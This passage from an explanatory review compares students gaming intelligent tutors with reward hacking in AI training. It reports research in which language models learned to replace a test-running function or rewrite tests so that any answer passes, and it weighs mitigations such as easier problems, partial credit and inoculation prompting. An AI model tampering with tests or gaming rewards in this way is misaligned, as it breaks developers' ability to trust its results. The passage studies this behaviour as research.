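The test statistics imply that the gaming analysis covered 21 lessons, which is very few for a list of 79 features. If none of the features were related to gaming or to one another, about four would still pass the usual significance test (p < 0.05) by chance. Baker and colleagues report three that passed it individually. The equation-solving feature explained 30% of the differences between lessons, but by a rough calculation, the best of 79 such unrelated features would explain at least that much about half the time.

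The real features overlap, so there are fewer independent chances for a false result than this calculation assumes. The researchers also sensibly grouped the features into six factors before comparing them with gaming. If all six factors were unrelated to gaming, there would be about a 6% chance that at least one would look as strong as the one they found. But they picked the other two features in the final model by looking at the same lessons, so the 56% is probably too high. The model might do much worse on new lessons.

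A single lesson can also have a large effect on the results in a sample this small. In some lessons, hints referred to a part of the screen that didn't exist. This error should confuse students, but it was associated with less gaming. It was common in only one lesson, which students happened to game rarely, and Baker and colleagues think the result is probably a statistical artefact.

The detector is another source of doubt, because a lesson's layout can change students' click patterns as well as how much they game. But a separate analysis gives some support to the finding about equation-solving lessons. Students were off task 4.4% of the time in these lessons and 14.1% in the others, a difference that remained significant after correcting for tests of all 79 features. Something about equation-solving lessons probably does keep students working.

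### The experiment with a redesigned lesson

A correlation between confusing lessons and gaming doesn't show that clearer lessons would reduce gaming. To test whether they would, Baker planned an experiment at Hopewell High School in 2010–11, using an algebra lesson on systems of equations that students gamed a lot. One group would use the original lesson. The second would use a version with a giant arrow showing where to work next and fewer purely abstract hints. The third would use that version with extra text to make the problems more interesting.

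Observers would record gaming, boredom and confusion, and tests would measure what students learned and whether they could apply it to new material. Comparing the second and third groups mattered because other research suggested that interesting details can make knowledge harder to transfer, so extra text might reduce gaming but leave students less able to apply what they had learned to new material.

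Baker hoped to reduce gaming without students noticing. Students would presumably notice a giant arrow, but they would have no reason to see it as a measure against gaming, so they would be less likely to look for a way round it than round a hint delay. A redesigned lesson also doesn't need a detector, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may make design changes easier to use on a large scale.

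Baker wrote in his retrospective that the experiment was under way. His group doesn't appear to have published results, and the project page still lists the number of students as "TBD". The idea that removing these features reduces gaming therefore still seems untested, at least in the form Baker proposed.

A redesigned lesson may improve how students practise without helping them learn more. More recently, Carvalho, Koedinger and Aleven (2026) used student data to redesign four units of a middle-school maths tutor, and compared the new version with the original in a classroom study of 123 students. Those who used the redesigned tutor spent more time working productively, practised more skills and reached greater total mastery, but the two groups had similar learning gains.

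The researchers were testing a general redesign method, not trying to remove the features linked to gaming. With 123 students, they could also have missed a small difference in learning. Still, the redesign raised the tutor's proxy for learning without a measurable gain in learning itself. If the Hopewell experiment had counted only problems finished or skills mastered, a good result would have been hard to interpret for the same reason.

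### Clearer wording

Wording is one of the easier things to change in a lesson. In *Math Content Readability, Student Reading Ability, and Behavior Associated with Gaming* (2025), Khanna, Mathieu and colleagues examined whether wording affects gaming in MATHia, the current version of the Cognitive Tutor. They work for Carnegie Learning, which makes MATHia.

The researchers first studied 3,361 middle-school students in a Massachusetts school district. They had no reading scores, so they used a model that predicts whether a student will pass a state English exam, based on the student's work in an introductory lesson. Students with better predicted reading gamed less (a correlation of −0.35). Part of this correlation may come from the method, because a student who games the introductory lesson probably makes many errors and asks for many hints, and so may look like a weak reader.

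Detected gaming averaged 19% in lessons with substantial text and 15% in the rest. Among the lessons with text, students gamed less when the problems were longer and more when the wording was less predictable. This resembles the corrected result from 2009, in which students also gamed less in lessons without text but more in lessons with only a little text. The pattern is less likely to be due to chance now that the newer analysis covers 443 lessons instead of 21. The analysis still doesn't show that longer problems reduce gaming.

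To test for cause and effect, Khanna and colleagues used data from a randomised experiment from the 2022–23 school year. In it, 8,036 students completed either the original version of a seventh-grade lesson on linear relationships or a version that Carnegie Learning's staff had rewritten to be clearer. The researchers treated the quarter of students with the lowest predicted reading ability as likely to have reading difficulties.

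Among the other students, detected gaming was 8.4% with the original text and 7.6% with the clearer text, a very small effect (0.08 standard deviations). Among the students likely to have reading difficulties, the researchers found no difference in gaming. Yet these students had benefited most from the rewriting, mastering the lesson at a 13% higher rate and in 30% less time, so the clearer text must have helped them in some way other than by reducing gaming.

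Clearer text may still reduce gaming among weak readers. That group had only about 2,000 students, and a study of that size would miss an effect of 0.08 standard deviations more than half the time. Khanna and colleagues also don't report a direct test of whether the effect differed between the two groups. They suggest that some weak readers may be using rapid hints as a reasonable way to make progress, in which case a detector could be flagging students who are trying to cope with the text.

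### Easier problems in AI training

AI researchers have also found a benefit from changing the training problems. Wong and colleagues prepared three equal-sized sets of problems for the programming task in which Qwen3-4B could replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set.

With no monitor, the model learned to hack in every run on the hard set but in only 60% of the runs on the easy set. When it did learn to hack on the easy set, it did so about 70 steps later on average. The easier training also left the model slightly better at honest programming, as measured by the same final test for all versions. The researchers doubled the length of the easy runs to check whether the easier training had only delayed hacking, and the amount of hacking barely changed.

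The likely reason lies in how this kind of training assigns credit. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the training procedure compares each attempt's reward, r, with the others:

advantage = (r − average reward for the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a high advantage more likely in future. Suppose for simplicity that passing the tests earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0. If 15 honest attempts at a hard problem fail and one hack passes, the hack has an advantage of about 3.9 and is the only attempt that training reinforces. If eight of the 15 honest attempts also pass on an easier problem, the hack's advantage falls to about 0.9, and training reinforces each of the eight honest solutions as much as the hack.

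Wong and colleagues ran each experiment only ten times, so the difference between 60% and 100% is four runs, which isn't quite statistically significant on its own. The delay is stronger evidence (p < 0.001), and they saw the same trends in runs with a monitor. But they tested only one small model, and in the biography task, easier problems slightly increased hacking when a probe monitored the model.

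The lesson study gives little support for making problems easier as well, although a student who can do a step has less need to game it, and Gong and colleagues found that students tended to game on skills they knew poorly. Of the study's 22 features concerning difficulty, complexity and time, only one belonged to the factor that predicted gaming. That feature was the use of one number for two different things, which is closer to ambiguity than to difficulty. None of the others predicted gaming significantly by itself, but with only 21 lessons the study could easily have missed a real effect.

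A tutor designer also has less freedom to choose problems than Wong and colleagues, who could replace hard problems with easier ones and still test the model on the original kind. Students have to learn the hard material eventually, and a tutor that picks problems to exercise weak skills will keep assigning it. The designer could introduce difficult steps more gradually, but would need an experiment to find out whether students then gamed them less.

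### The Help Tutor

Students may also game because they don't know how to use help, or have the wrong idea about what it is for. In *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, Roll, Aleven and colleagues list some mistaken rules that students seem to follow. One is "If I get the answer correct => I achieved the goal", which treats the tutor's proxy as the purpose of the lesson. Another is that asking for hints will always reduce their skill level.

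Under first-action scoring, the second belief is often true, although a hint carries no further penalty once the student has made an error on the step. If a tutor encourages students to ask for help when they need it but lowers their skill bars when they do, they have good reason to ignore the advice.

The Help Tutor tried to correct such habits. It ran alongside a geometry tutor and compared each student's actions with Aleven and colleagues' model of good help-seeking. Under this model, students should try a step if they know how to do it, and otherwise ask for a hint and take time to read it. When a student did something else, the Help Tutor immediately showed a message recommending a better action. It did not block the student's choice, because Roll and colleagues wanted students to learn to make these decisions themselves.

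Aleven and colleagues had earlier applied the model to existing records and reported in 2004 that 72% of students' actions were unproductive. That figure covers more than gaming. It counts every action that departed from the model, including answering too hastily, avoiding a hint that would probably have helped, and stubbornly trying to solve a step without help, which is almost the opposite of hint abuse.

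In the first experiment with the Help Tutor, the corresponding figure was 17%. The drop from 72% is not evidence that students had improved, because the two figures come from different students. The researchers had probably also made the model more lenient, because few students would tolerate a tutor that flagged seven in ten of their actions. In that experiment, students who made more help-seeking errors improved less between the pre-test and the post-test (a correlation of −0.42), so the model seemed to detect behaviour relevant to learning.

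Roll and colleagues ran two classroom experiments, each comparing students who had the extra support with students who used the ordinary geometry tutor.

| | First experiment, 2005 | Second experiment, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 60 | 84 |
| Average time per student | 4.5 hours | 12 hours |
| Support for help-seeking | Help Tutor | Help Tutor, a classroom lesson with a video, and exercises in judging one's own skills |
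| Use of hints in the tutor | Improved | Improved |
| Geometry learning, compared with the ordinary tutor | No difference | No difference |

Students with the Help Tutor made fewer help-seeking errors, asked for fewer bottom-out hints and spent longer reading the hints they did request. These improvements became consistently significant only after extended use. Students did not become much more careful about trying answers, so the support seems to have reduced hint abuse more than guessing. The researchers suggest that students working on a step paid little attention to the Help Tutor's messages until they got stuck.

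Some of the change lasted after the support ended. In the month after the second experiment, when everyone used the ordinary tutor, students who had received the support spent an average of 12 seconds on a hint before asking for another, compared with 8 seconds for the rest. They also tended not to click as far through the hints, although that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The Help Tutor was no longer sending them messages, so they can't have been slowing down just to avoid those messages.

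But the habits didn't carry over to the paper tests. Roll and colleagues built optional hints into some of the test questions, and students didn't use these hints better in either experiment. In the second experiment, students did give better answers to questions about help-seeking. For example, they had to choose whether to check the calculation, type the same answer again or ask for a hint if the tutor rejected an answer they thought they knew. Knowing the recommended choice evidently wasn't enough to change what they did on the test.

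The lack of any gain in geometry is the most important result. If poor help-seeking caused much of the poor learning associated with it, better use of hints should have raised test scores at least a little. Instead, Roll and colleagues describe a "virtual tie" across the three units they tested. They doubt that the improvement in help-seeking was too small to produce a clear gain, because they would then have expected at least a trend.

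They offer two other explanations. Students who don't care about learning geometry may both use help badly and learn little, in which case improving their hint habits would not address the cause. Or students may need to do more with a hint than look at it for longer. The Help Tutor could check how long a hint was on the screen, but not whether the student understood it. The student who read a hint aloud to Zhang and colleagues and then typed in the number it contained would have passed a check on reading time.

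The two experiments are better evidence than the correlational studies on whether gaming causes poor learning, because they changed how students used help and then measured what the students learned. Their results suggest that a correlation such as −0.42 does not show how much learning a tutor could recover by reducing hint abuse. But the support did little to make students' answers more careful, so the experiments are weaker evidence about what would happen if a tutor also stopped students from guessing.

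### Feedback on steps

The Help Tutor assessed how students worked, whether or not their answers were right. AI developers can similarly score the steps a model takes as well as the final result, which is called process supervision. Rewarding each sound step should reduce the advantage of reaching the right result through unsound ones.

But smaller units of credit don't prevent gaming by themselves, as systematic guessing and the boat that circled to collect green blocks show. The scoring also has to distinguish good steps from steps that only look good. The Help Tutor's problems with reading time show how hard this can be.

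Wong and colleagues tried a simple form of more detailed reward on their programming task. Normally, the model earned credit for correctness only if its program passed every test. With partial credit, a program that passed seven tests out of ten earned 70% of the credit. Hacking took over slightly later with partial credit, but the difference was not significant, and hacking was almost as common in the end. Two runs with partial credit also went wrong in a new way, as the model wrote longer and longer answers until it ran out of space.

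The delay, if real, fits the explanation for the easier problems. Partial credit raises the average reward in a group, so the first hacks exceed it by less. But this experiment is weak evidence about process supervision, because the tests check what the finished program does, not how the model arrived at it. A closer counterpart to the Help Tutor would score the model's decisions as it works, such as whether it looked for the cause of an error before changing the code, and then check the finished programs with tests not used in training.

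### Permitting the exploit during training

In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model to use an exploit during training, then remove the instruction. If a model finds a hack by itself, training may strengthen a general habit of hacking. Telling the model to hack may limit that habit to hacking when told to, so the model should stop once the instruction is removed.

Khalifa and colleagues tested this on their number puzzle with two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They first trained both on the worked solutions that included a few examples of cheating. During reinforcement learning, they told the models in the prompt that the task had a loophole and that they could rewrite the test to make any answer pass. The models did so nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed this explanation, both models almost entirely stopped cheating.

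However, a model can stop hacking without being good at the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues compared several methods on the Qwen2.5 model. All of them brought hacking below 20%, but they had very different effects on honest success.

| Method | Honest success at the puzzle |
|---|---|
| Strict warning against hacking in the training prompt | Fell to zero |
| Milder warning in the training prompt | Settled near 40% |
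| Inoculation prompting | Fell early in training, then partly recovered |
| Lower reward for detected hacks | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing cheating examples before reinforcement learning | Reached about 78% |

It isn't surprising that inoculation prompting did poorly on this measure. A model that rewrites the test on almost every attempt earns full reward whether or not it solves the puzzle, so training does little to improve its arithmetic. The best method was to remove the bad examples before the model had learned the trick from them. The nearest classroom equivalent, stopping students from showing one another how to game the tutor, would be much harder to arrange.

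Inoculation prompting also depends on knowing the exploit in advance, since the prompt in this experiment described it exactly. The experiment used one puzzle with an obvious hack, so it doesn't show whether permission to use one exploit would protect a model against others its developers hadn't noticed.

No one seems to have tested a counterpart with tutors. None of the tutor experiments described here gave students permission to game and then withdrew it to see whether they gamed less. A designer could try this by telling half of a class that they could go straight to the bottom-out hint during the first few lessons.

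The theory behind inoculation prompting gives little reason to expect this to work on students. The method is supposed to prevent training from turning a hack into a general habit, but students who dislike the tutor or want to finish quickly already have a reason to game it. Some might use the free hints as worked examples and learn from them. Others would lose several lessons of practice, so an experiment would have to test students' maths as well as count how often they gamed afterwards.
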